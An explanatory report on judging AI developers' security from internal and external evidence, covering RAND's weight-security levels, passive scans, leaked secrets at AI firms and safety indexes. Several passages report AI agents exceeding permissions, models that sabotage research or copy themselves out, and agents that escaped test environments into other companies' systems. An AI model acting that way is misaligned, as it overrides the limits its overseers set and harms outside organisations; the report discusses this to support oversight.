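# Combining internal and external security evidence to assess AI developers

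## What is being judged, and what counts as security evidence?

A security assessment of an AI developer is a judgement of how well a company that builds AI models protects what it holds against theft, tampering and disruption. It covers the organisation (its staff, buildings, computers and suppliers), not how its models behave in conversation. Customers, insurers, investors and governments have reasons to want one. The main obstacle is that most of the measures protecting a company's valuable files run on private networks, and the company usually decides who can see them, although anyone can look at its websites, public code and published policies.

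### What a developer has to protect

Model weights have drawn the most attention. These are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs far less. The report cites an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

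Unpublished research methods are harder to secure than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, describes them as techniques and design know-how scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some can be explained in a short conversation. They are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods meant that the computation a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, given enough chips, data and engineers.

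For training data, tampering may matter more than theft, because much of the data comes from the public web or commercial sellers and was never under the developer's exclusive control. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, cites a 2023 experiment in which as few as 100 planted examples could manipulate a model's output.

Developers also hold customer data, such as conversations and uploaded files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists theft of user data alongside model theft as an information security risk. Developers also have internal AI systems, both models that spend months inside the company before release and the coding assistants and research tools that staff use every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to the company's code can leak restricted material to an employee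 who has no clearance for it.

These assets need integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which theft breaks, from integrity, which unauthorised changes break. A developer could prevent any theft of its weights and still release a model that somebody had altered. Availability means that systems keep running when people need them. The RAND report of 2024 covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and excludes integrity, availability, training data and source code. A good result on its scale is therefore weak evidence that a customer's uploaded files are safe.

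### Who might attack

Security failures at AI developers can involve outside attackers, people who already have access, or suppliers. An AI Frontiers commentary recounts that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. The same commentary describes a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. According to a second-hand account in the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

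States have far more money and patience than most other attackers, and their attacks are difficult to count. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence that a developer can resist a state attack.

The newest entry on the list is the developer's own AI. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps, often with real accounts and permissions, and it may exceed those permissions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classifies models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as "a distinct form of insider threat". Its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat, on the reasoning that defences against states would also address much of it. RAND defines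 its attacker classes by people, time and money, and has no separate class for a developer's own AI.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a Security Level, SL1 to SL5. A system's level indicates the strongest class of attack it can probably resist. Each level adds controls to those of the level below, and the last column of the table gives one addition per level.

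| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | A control that the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several people must approve each full copy of the weights |
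| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place that stores the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

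RAND's limits on data output show how a control can tighten from SL3 to SL4. At SL3, approved researchers can run their own code on the weights if the environment restricts what comes out, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model, so stealing the whole model this way would take centuries. The SL3 limit applies only to some ways of reaching the weights, and software may enforce it. At SL4, the limit applies to every continuous connection out of the protected area, and physical equipment enforces it, such as cables with limited bandwidth, so an attacker who has taken over the software still cannot raise it.

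By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim as much for most operations. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. It defined each level by an outcome and gave a separate benchmark, a list of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum. The benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a company could implement every measure on a list and still have its weights stolen. Strength in one area also does not offset weakness in another, so excellent software security does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly defended machine.

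The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Beyond that, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL2 therefore has a more settled meaning than a claim to have reached SL4.

RAND has since extended the scale without changing its substance. The June 2024 revision of the report added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix on attack methods. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the attacker classes and five levels from 2024, but relabelled the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel set for research methods, ISL1 to ISL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once, so "SL3"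 alone is now ambiguous between weights and research methods. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, separately produced the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which uses RAND's term for the top level and adds integrity and availability to the objectives.

The attacker classes may become outdated sooner than the levels. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the team behind the 2024 scale, predicts that AI models will make attackers with modest resources more capable. If that is right, ten professionals with $1 million will be able to do more each year, and a developer that wants to stay at SL3 will have to keep improving its defences.

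### Existence, design and operation of a control

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a security failure. One example is requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. RAND asks for a similar control at SL3. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy, the system must record it, and no more than 20 people may be able to make copies.

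The control exists if the company has adopted the rule and built an approval step into its systems. Reading the policy document and looking at the approval screen would be enough to confirm that it exists.

Auditors use "design effectiveness" to mean whether a control would work if everyone carried it out as written. A two-approval requirement fails this test if the system accepts both approvals from one employee with two accounts, or if an administrator can bypass approval by reading the storage directly. RAND similarly warns that a "force submit" feature or direct access to the files would defeat two-person approval of changes to sensitive code. The design also has to fit the attacker, since requiring two approvals can stop one disgruntled engineer but not a foreign intelligence service that has bribed both approvers.

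Operating effectiveness is whether staff and machines actually carried out the control over a period, and checking it requires records. For example, six months of storage logs might show 40 full copies of the weights, while the approval system holds only 38 matching requests, each with two names and a date before the copy. The control's design may be sound, but two copies have no recorded approval and somebody has to explain them. Even if all 40 copies had matching requests, that would be weak evidence if an insider could delete lines from the storage log. RAND therefore asks for logs that nobody can edit afterwards, as early as SL2.

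A company can do well on any one of these points and fail on the others. For example, it may comply fully with a badly designed rule, or stop following a well-designed one soon after introducing it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Outside-in observation needs nobody's permission because it uses only what the organisation exposes to the internet: domain names, server software, open services, public code, and passwords or keys that have ended up in public places. It can catch serious failures. AI Frontiers mentions a case from January 2025 in which security researchers discovered a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But outside-in observation cannot check the approval step for copying model weights, which runs inside the company and leaves no trace that a scanner could detect.

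The developer's own published statements reveal more about its internal security, but only what it chooses to disclose. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced more than 100 security controls aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. In its report on these measures, Anthropic conceded that the first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. Such a statement is fair evidence that a control exists, but it cannot establish how the control is designed or how it operates, because readers cannot inspect the approval system or count the exceptions. Vaguer claims are weaker evidence. Google's published description of Gemini 2.5, quoted by AI Frontiers, calls the model "aligned with RAND SL2", but RAND set up no compliance regime, so there is no agreed test for being "aligned".

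An authorised audit requires the developer's consent or a legal power. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need "deep, secure access to non-public information", because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and outsiders are right to distrust companies' assessments of themselves. To assess two-person approval, an auditor with enough access can read the system's configuration, compare the logs and interview the people who hold copying rights, and can therefore examine the control's existence, design and operation. The audit's conclusions apply only to the systems, sites, period and threats it covered, and even accurate conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Audits also differ in how far the auditor relied on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to express this.

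In controlled testing, a team tries to defeat the defences under agreed rules and safeguards, again with the developer's permission. At SL3, RAND calls for a highly skilled outside team with substantial funding, employee credentials, and access to the system's design and code. Such a team might log in as an ordinary engineer and try to copy a dummy file, protected exactly as the weights are, without a second approval. If the team succeeds, the control has a flaw, regardless of the written policy. If it fails, the developer knows that this team found no way through in the time it had, which is some reassurance against attackers of similar skill but much less against a state. A test in October also doesn't show whether staff followed the rule in March.

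"Internal" and "external" can describe either who examines the evidence or where the evidence lies. An outside firm that reads a developer's access logs, for example, is an external examiner of internal evidence. From here on, both words refer to where the evidence lies. External evidence is anything that anyone can obtain without the developer's cooperation, including the developer's published statements. Internal evidence, such as configurations, logs, staff interviews and the results of authorised tests, is available only if the developer agrees to share it or the law compels it to.

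## What can be learned about an AI developer from outside?

External evidence about an AI developer comes from the technical traces its systems leave on the internet and the documents that the company and others publish about it. A small team can collect both for dozens or even hundreds of companies and repeat the work a few months later. Assessors usually publish the result as a letter grade or a percentage. Its meaning depends on what evidence they examined, what they discarded and how they combined the rest.

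### How a passive assessment works

In a passive assessment, the assessor uses only existing records and web pages that any visitor could load, without trying passwords or breaking into machines. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, describe the procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In March 2026 they assessed 129 organisations, including ship-owners, ports, ferry operators and maritime software vendors, and in November they scanned 123 of them again. AI developers also have domains, mail servers and web applications, so the same steps apply to them.

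The work begins with asset attribution, or deciding which domains, addresses, accounts and code repositories belong to the organisation. Vallet and Monnier selected organisations from the member lists of French maritime bodies, added some large international operators, and kept those with web infrastructure they could analyse. They then searched for each organisation's main domains and subdomains in public sources such as certificate transparency logs, which record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When a company obtains a certificate for a new test server, the server's name usually appears in those logs, even if the company didn't mean to advertise it.

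Mistakes in attribution affect the final grade. An assessor who overlooks a subsidiary will miss its open database, and one who includes an internet address the company stopped renting last year will blame the company for the new user's faults. Deciding which systems belong to an AI developer is especially hard because its products may run on rented cloud servers and its engineers may keep work-related code in personal accounts.

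Vallet and Monnier collected their data with thirteen automated modules. The table groups the main checks by source.

| Source | What the assessor looks for | What a weakness could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and mail records | Rules that tell recipients how to treat forged mail | Sending mail in the organisation's name |
| Encryption certificates | Certificates that have expired or don't match the site | Imitating a site or intercepting its traffic |
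| Internet-scan records | Open services, and software versions with known flaws | Direct entry to a server |
| Search engines and web archives | Internal documents, error pages and administration pages | Reading files meant to stay private |
| Code that web pages load | Keys left in the code | Using the organisation's accounts |
| Cloud storage and old domain entries | Storage that lists its contents; subdomains that point to abandoned cloud resources | Copying files, or taking over a subdomain |
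| Breach databases | The organisation's domain in published collections of stolen data | Logging in with a stolen or reused password |

Mail records gave the most findings. Three standards protect a domain against forged mail. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain, DKIM lets a recipient check a digital signature, and DMARC tells the recipient's server what to do with messages that fail those checks. An organisation can set its DMARC policy to "none", which requests no action against forged mail. Vallet and Monnier found that 31% of organisations used this setting and another 29% had no DMARC record, so 60% had no enforced policy. DMARC is one of the few controls whose design an outsider can judge as well as its existence, because the whole policy is in a public record.

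The researchers checked for open services by looking up records in Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and stores how each machine responds. They themselves made only ordinary web requests, which kept them within French criminal law on computer intrusion. Relying on Shodan made the results less certain, because its records can be out of date and its list of known flaws depends on the software version that a server reports. An operator can fix a flaw without changing the reported version, in which case the record still shows a vulnerable server.

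Passive collection can easily become active by accident. During the November scan, the researchers' tool also unintentionally opened direct connections to nine database and remote-access ports on about 150 addresses. It found 84 open ports, which Vallet and Monnier left out of every figure. They removed the probe and disclosed the mistake.

After collecting candidate findings, Vallet and Monnier checked each one by hand to remove false ones. Some of the false findings came from content-delivery networks and web firewalls, which answer requests in place of the organisation's own server. Others were error pages that the software misclassified as real files, keys that developers publish on purpose, and folders of scientific data that the owner wanted people to download. The researchers kept 475 findings, or 3.7 per organisation, but do not report how many they discarded, so readers cannot estimate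 how inaccurate the scan would have been without the manual check.

The researchers then rated each finding by the access it would give an attacker. A database port open to the whole internet and credentials in a public file both count as critical. They rated 20 findings critical, 68 high, 207 medium and 180 low. The researchers devised this scale themselves. Passive data also cannot confirm that an attack would succeed, since a reachable database may still have a strong password.

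To give each organisation a single rating, Vallet and Monnier used its most severe finding. This put 14 organisations (11%) at critical, 45 (35%) at high, 51 (40%) at medium and 7 (5%) at low. They detected nothing at the other 12. A different rule can change the order of the groups they compared. French organisations did worse than international operators on the average number of findings (4.0 against 2.3) and on the share with a high or critical finding (49% against 35%). But they did better on the share with a critical finding, at 10 of 103 (about 10%) against 4 of 26 (15%). Four companies are too few to support a conclusion about international operators.

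Rating an organisation by its worst finding is reasonable because an attacker may need only one way in, but a large organisation has more servers and therefore more chances of one bad mistake. Counting findings is also reasonable because the total better reflects routine upkeep, but it lets a dozen missing mail records outweigh an open database. Across all 129 organisations, email authentication made up 37% of the 475 findings, documents and pages exposed through search engines 27%, and open ports and known flaws 24%. The rarer findings were often more alarming. One ship-owner's website served a configuration file with keys in clear text, and anyone on the internet could reach the video-surveillance equipment of a major port.

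Passive assessments are easy to repeat, so they can track change, but a finding that disappears has not necessarily been fixed. In March the researchers sent private reports for 43 of the domains. By November, 52% of the critical and high findings they could recheck had disappeared where they had sent a report, and 54% where they had not. The two groups contained only 44 and 35 findings, so the reports may still have had a modest effect. Some ports may also have dropped out because Shodan's record had expired, and the search-engine queries went through a different provider in November. A company's rating can therefore rise because of a gap in the data. It is safer to conclude that a problem remains when the finding is still visible. In November, 21 serious findings were still visible at organisations that had received a report, including three cloud storage areas whose contents anyone could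 list.

### Leaked secrets at AI companies

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI companies from public code. Most of it is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and some of it contains secrets (the keys, tokens and passwords that let one piece of software log in to another). In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a search for such secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent privately held AI companies that includes Anthropic but excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the companies.

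Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners skip. It searched the history of GitHub repositories, where keys remain after programmers delete them from the current version. It also searched copies of repositories, known as forks, which can expose material even after their owner deletes them, as well as the logs of automated jobs and the short code snippets that GitHub calls gists. Wiz looked for key formats that many tools fail to recognise, such as those of the AI companies Perplexity and Groq and of Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs.

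The researchers searched the personal accounts of the companies' staff as well as the official company accounts. They started with publicly listed members, then considered followers of the company's account, people with the company's name in their profile, contributors to its code, and matching users on other platforms. They confirmed or rejected these candidates using manual and automated checks. This is asset attribution applied to people, and it finds leaks that a scan of official repositories would miss. Wiz found a secret even for a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. The method is also more prone to error, because an engineer's personal project may have nothing to do with the employer.

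Wiz found leaks at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies that had a GitHub presence, though some accounts give the figure as a share of all 50. Wiz's own overview says it looked at 50 companies and found leaks at 65%, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* also uses 50 as the total. But Wiz's findings describe the group as the Forbes AI 50 "minus the few without a GitHub presence". The arithmetic supports the findings, since no whole number of companies is 65% of 50 (32 would be 64% and 33 would be 66%). If Wiz left out between one and four companies, then 30, 31 or 32 companies had a leak, which is 60% to 64% of the full list. The excluded companies can't be counted as free of leaks, because Wiz had nothing of theirs to scan.

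Very different leaks also count equally in the percentage. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, Wiz found keys that could manage the company's account on its own monitoring platform and list its members. At ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, it found a plain-text key in a configuration file. The most serious case was at a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. A token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing models, and employees' keys exposed training data for many private models.

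That last case shows that outside observation can sometimes reach the assets that matter most at an AI developer. Wiz doesn't say whether the 1,000 models included the company's best work or were mostly old experiments, or how it verified the secrets. Finding out what a token gives access to normally means using it to query the service, a step that Vallet and Monnier ruled out for themselves. A "verified" secret may therefore be stronger evidence than a passive finding because the researcher did slightly more than observe.

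Wiz found no exposed secrets at one company with 60 public repositories and 28 members, and it thinks the likely reason is good secrets management. That inference is plausible because the company has so much public code, but it would be weaker for a company with three repositories.

Companies' responses to Wiz's warnings are also evidence. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of the disclosures failed to reach the company or received no reply. Many companies had no official channel for reporting leaks. A company that outsiders cannot warn will stay exposed for longer, and anyone can check whether a reporting address exists. Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The specific cases are harder to doubt than the general tone of its post, since two of them involve named companies that fixed the problem.

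### How 1,140 stolen credentials became 1,140 breaches

Cybernews, an online publication about security, runs a Business Digital Index that grades companies on signals visible from outside. In 2025 it graded ten providers of large language models. ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk*, a second-hand account, reports that half of them received an A, OpenAI a D and Inflection AI an F. American providers averaged 87.5 points and Chinese providers 79.5, and no Chinese provider scored above a C.

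The inputs resembled those of the French study. Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the results, lists custom scans, search engines for internet-connected devices, and the reputation of addresses and domain names. All ten providers had weaknesses in how they configured TLS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Because every provider failed this check, it cannot help a customer choose among them unless the assessor also publishes how serious each weakness is.

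Cybernews also counted breaches at five of the ten providers, including 1,140 at OpenAI. ComplexDiscovery explains that most of the OpenAI incidents involved user credentials, typically stolen from users' own devices by infostealers (malicious software that copies saved passwords), and that the incidents were not direct breaches of OpenAI's infrastructure. But Tech.co told readers that OpenAI "has suffered a security breach 1,140 times", which most people would take to mean that attackers had broken into the company that many times.

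Suppose a student saves a ChatGPT password in a browser and later installs a pirated game containing an infostealer. The program copies every saved password and sends them to a criminal, who sells or publishes the collection. A researcher who searches the collection for OpenAI's domain then counts the student's login as a stolen OpenAI credential, even though OpenAI's servers worked as intended and the attacker got one person's account.

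A count of stolen logins grows with the number of customers. If two providers have identical defences and one has a hundred times as many users, it will have roughly a hundred times as many stolen logins. An employee's stolen login, unlike a customer's, may open internal systems. To measure the company's own exposure, the assessor has to separate staff accounts from customer accounts, remove duplicates and old passwords, and report what remains. The single total of 1,140 was given without any of these steps.

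The correction also warrants some caution, because ComplexDiscovery used AI tools to prepare its article and attributes "most" of the incidents to stolen credentials without describing the rest. Still, its explanation fits the way breach databases work much better than a thousand separate intrusions would. Neither account makes clear how much these credentials lowered OpenAI's grade, so the D cannot be treated as a measure of OpenAI's own systems alone.

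Responsibility for hosting faults can also be unclear. ComplexDiscovery reports that nearly 40% of the systems of Perplexity AI and EleutherAI, a research group, were vulnerable because of inadequate hosting security. It says such faults usually come from the cloud customer's misconfiguration, missing updates and weak access controls, not from the use of a cloud provider. If the assessor attributed the servers to the right developer, these findings are better evidence about that developer than passwords stolen from its customers.

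Press coverage also made the sample size unclear. Business News Wales' *Industry-wide Studies Reveal ‘Security Issues in Most AI Tools’* reports that 84% of AI tool providers have suffered breaches, shortly before it introduces the analysis of ten providers. Since 84% of ten companies is not a whole number, the figure must describe some other group. Readers can do little with it unless they know which group that is and whether "breach" again included passwords stolen from users.

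### Published documents as evidence

In August 2026 Cybernews published a much larger ranking, of 500 AI companies in 36 countries, and this time based the security score on documents. The score covers three items, according to Orosa in *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*: a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws; a certificate under ISO 27001 or SOC 2, two common schemes for examining a company's security practices; and a web page about security and trust. The average was 32 out of 100, so if the three items count equally, companies could show about one of them on average.

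Security makes up only 20% of the score and public reviews make up 35%, so a company that got zero for security could still score 80, above the 75 needed for the title "AI Trustworthiness Leader". Two of the four members of the ranking's advisory board also work for Mediatech, the company that owns Cybernews. Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* reports that organisational transparency scored highest of all the categories, with an average of 90, largely because basic corporate information is public anyway.

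The ranking is more informative about user data. Orosa reports that 42% of the companies said nothing about whether they train models on user data, and another 21% used only vague language. About 65% did not clearly state how long they keep it. These disclosure failures matter to a customer who wants to know where uploaded files end up, but they do not show that the files are easy to steal.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies using a panel of experts rather than a checklist like Cybernews's. The institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside researchers and governance specialists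 then graded the companies in the domains they had expertise in, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

Companies could add to the public record by answering a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing. Others covered external testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, but no part dealt specifically with information security.

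The index offers almost no evidence about how well companies protect model weights. The institute writes that it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. It also cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's C+, the highest overall grade, therefore rates its safety practices in general, not its resistance to theft.

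Some of the panel's comments do concern security. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. They credited Z.ai, a Chinese developer with an overall grade of D-, with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from internal use. A customer interested in security would learn more from these comments than from the overall grades.

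In August 2026 GuideLight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, graded five companies on whether they can contain and supervise their most advanced models. This overlaps with security because an AI agent that exceeds its permissions is a kind of insider threat. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación, GuideLight checked dozens of reports about the companies' practices for six measures, including model containment, effective monitoring and third-party review. GuideLight did this work after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems.

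| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | GuideLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google (the institute graded Google DeepMind) | C | C | D+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |

The two sets of grades agree on the leaders but disagree about Meta and xAI. The institute's reviewers credited Meta with a published framework that described risks and threats in more detail. GuideLight found few concrete plans at either company and ranked Meta last. It gave Google some credit for its newest safety plans but marked it down for not yet implementing them. A grader who works from documents can separate plans from implementation only when the documents show how far the work has progressed. If a company announces a plan and never mentions it again, an outsider has no good way to tell whether staff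 carried it out.

### Controls that companies keep to themselves

All of these graders face the objection that a company with secret controls can receive the same mark as a company with no controls. Orosa points out that in the Cybernews ranking, a company with tight internal security scores zero if it has published none of the three items. Companies can also have good reasons for silence, since a detailed description of how they protect their weights would help someone planning to steal them. The Future of Life Institute accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor strategy and implementation.

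Mistral, the French company that finished last in the institute's index, made a related complaint. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its complaint is fair with respect to weight theft, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. But Mistral still has unreleased models, customer data and internal systems to protect, and users of an open model need to know that nobody has tampered with it.

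Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered the survey. The reply is partly fair, because a company that declines to answer has weak grounds to complain that the graders lacked information. Survey participation is also one of the index's indicators, and the survey gave companies a fair chance to explain policies such as whistleblowing. But the institute publishes the responses in full, so a company could not have used the survey to describe a confidential control, which made it a poor way to prove that the weights were safe.

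Compare the Cloud defends grading public information on more practical grounds. This approach limits the depth of an assessment, but it reflects what a business customer can realistically check without the seller's help. A customer choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers may reasonably prefer the one that publishes a certificate and an address for reporting security problems, even if the other has better security.

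How much an outsider can infer from a company's silence about a security measure depends on how difficult or risky it would have been to publish the information. An address for reporting security flaws takes almost no effort to publish and is useless if nobody can find it, so its absence is fair evidence that the company has no working process for handling reports. But a well-defended company might keep the exact arrangement of approvals and network barriers around its model weights secret as readily as a badly defended one, so an outsider can learn very little from silence about it.

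A company's published statements need similar care. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally as dangerous thresholds approached. The institute also said that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring messages did not match the companies' conduct. An assessor who relies on a published security commitment should therefore record its date and check whether a later version has replaced it. Admissions of weakness are more credible, because a company gains little by inventing them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic conceded that its new protections would almost certainly be imperfect, but the admission was too general to show where the gaps were.

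AI developers are also publishing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate measure of how much AI developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. If developers publish less, grades based on documents may fall even where security has stayed the same or improved.

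## How well do external measurements predict security failures?

The grades and scans described above help a customer or insurer only if organisations that look worse from outside go on to have more security failures. Several research teams have tested this on thousands of organisations, though not on AI developers as a group. Their results depend on what they counted as a failure, from an infected office computer to a publicly reported breach, and on whether they took their measurements before the failures occurred.

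### Infected computers

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) studied botnet infections using 3.2 billion measurements that the rating company Bitsight collected on 36,982 organisations in 2015. A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. Infected computers regularly contact internet addresses that the software generates, so a monitoring firm registered some of those addresses and recorded which machines made contact. For each organisation, the study counted the days on which each of its internet addresses showed an infection and divided the total by the number of employees.

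They compared infections with three outside signals: files that people on the organisation's network shared through BitTorrent, which exchanges files directly between computers; faults in TLS encryption; and the share of open services that were risky, such as databases anyone could reach. File sharing had a correlation of 0.725 with infections, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. The signals that most resemble an ordinary security scan had much weaker correlations, at 0.176 for faulty TLS configuration, 0.174 for faulty certificates and 0.138 for risky services.

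According to the study's regression equation, an organisation with one shared file per employee would have 318 times as many infections per employee as one without file sharing, other things being equal. But nine in ten of the organisations with any file sharing had fewer than 0.02 shared files per employee. At 0.02, the same equation gives a ratio of about 12, which is still large.

Edwards and colleagues averaged the signals and the infections over the same year, so their results show that the two occur together but don't show that one predicts the other. In a preliminary check of a small set of data breaches, they also found that the breached organisations were more likely to have botnet infections and file sharing. That check did not adjust for size, and larger organisations have more computers to infect and more data to steal.

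### Incidents reported in public

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to forecast security incidents by applying machine learning to 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Five recorded configuration faults, such as untrusted certificates, and one recorded the network's size. The rest tracked how many of the network's addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how those numbers rose and fell over the previous weeks. The incidents came from more than 1,000 public reports dated August 2013 to December 2014. The researchers trained the program on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones.

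At its main setting, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At a stricter setting, the figures were 88% and 4%. The forecasts were about as accurate with measurements up to a year old. These are good results for a method that needs no help from the organisations it assesses.

The choice of comparison group probably made prediction easier, however. The victims came from public incident databases, while the researchers drew the non-victims at random from about 2.9 million blocks of registered internet addresses. An organisation prominent enough for its breach to be reported is likely to differ from a random block of addresses in many ways unrelated to security. The researchers also couldn't always match an incident to the victim's own network. When someone defaced the website of the City of Mansfield, Ohio,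 they had to use measurements of the entire network of Linode, the cloud company hosting the site, so the program learned partly from data about Linode's other customers.

Liu and colleagues also tried the program on the five largest breaches of 2014. They calculated that, with an alarm threshold of 0.85, it would have flagged four of them and missed the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. But one of the four, Home Depot, scored 0.85, at the threshold, and their chart has no score for JP Morgan Chase, only for Online Tech, a hosting service the bank used. This is too little evidence to show that the method works for large, well-defended companies.

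### How many flagged firms would have a breach?

A flagged firm's chance of a breach depends partly on how common breaches are, so a detection rate of 90% does not mean that the chance is 90%. In a hypothetical example, an insurer screens 10,000 firms, of which 2% will have a breach within a year, using a test that flags 90% of those that will have a breach and 10% of the others.

| | Breach within a year | No breach | Total |
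|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged firms, or about 16%, have a breach. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 49 times as many safe firms as future victims. A flag still raises a firm's estimated risk from 2% to 16%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.2%. An insurer can use that difference to set prices across thousands of policies, but a customer who drops a supplier because of a flag will usually lose one that would not have had a breach that year.

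In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few victims. If a test caught all 200 future victims but kept the 10% false-alarm rate, about 17% of the firms it flagged would be future victims. With the stricter rates, where the test catches 88% of victims and has a 4% false-alarm rate, that share would be about 31%. Liu and colleagues argue that catching victims matters more than avoiding false alarms, because the aim is prevention. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a quick check, but much less so if it leads to a cancelled contract.

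Reported victims were far rarer in the researchers' own data, at fewer than 1,000 among roughly 2.9 million address blocks. A 10% false-alarm rate across all the blocks would produce about 290,000 wrong flags, alongside at most 900 correct ones, although some flags counted as wrong would be for organisations whose breaches nobody reported. The researchers point out that a program that called every organisation safe would be useless despite being more than 99% accurate.

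### What ratings add to size and sector

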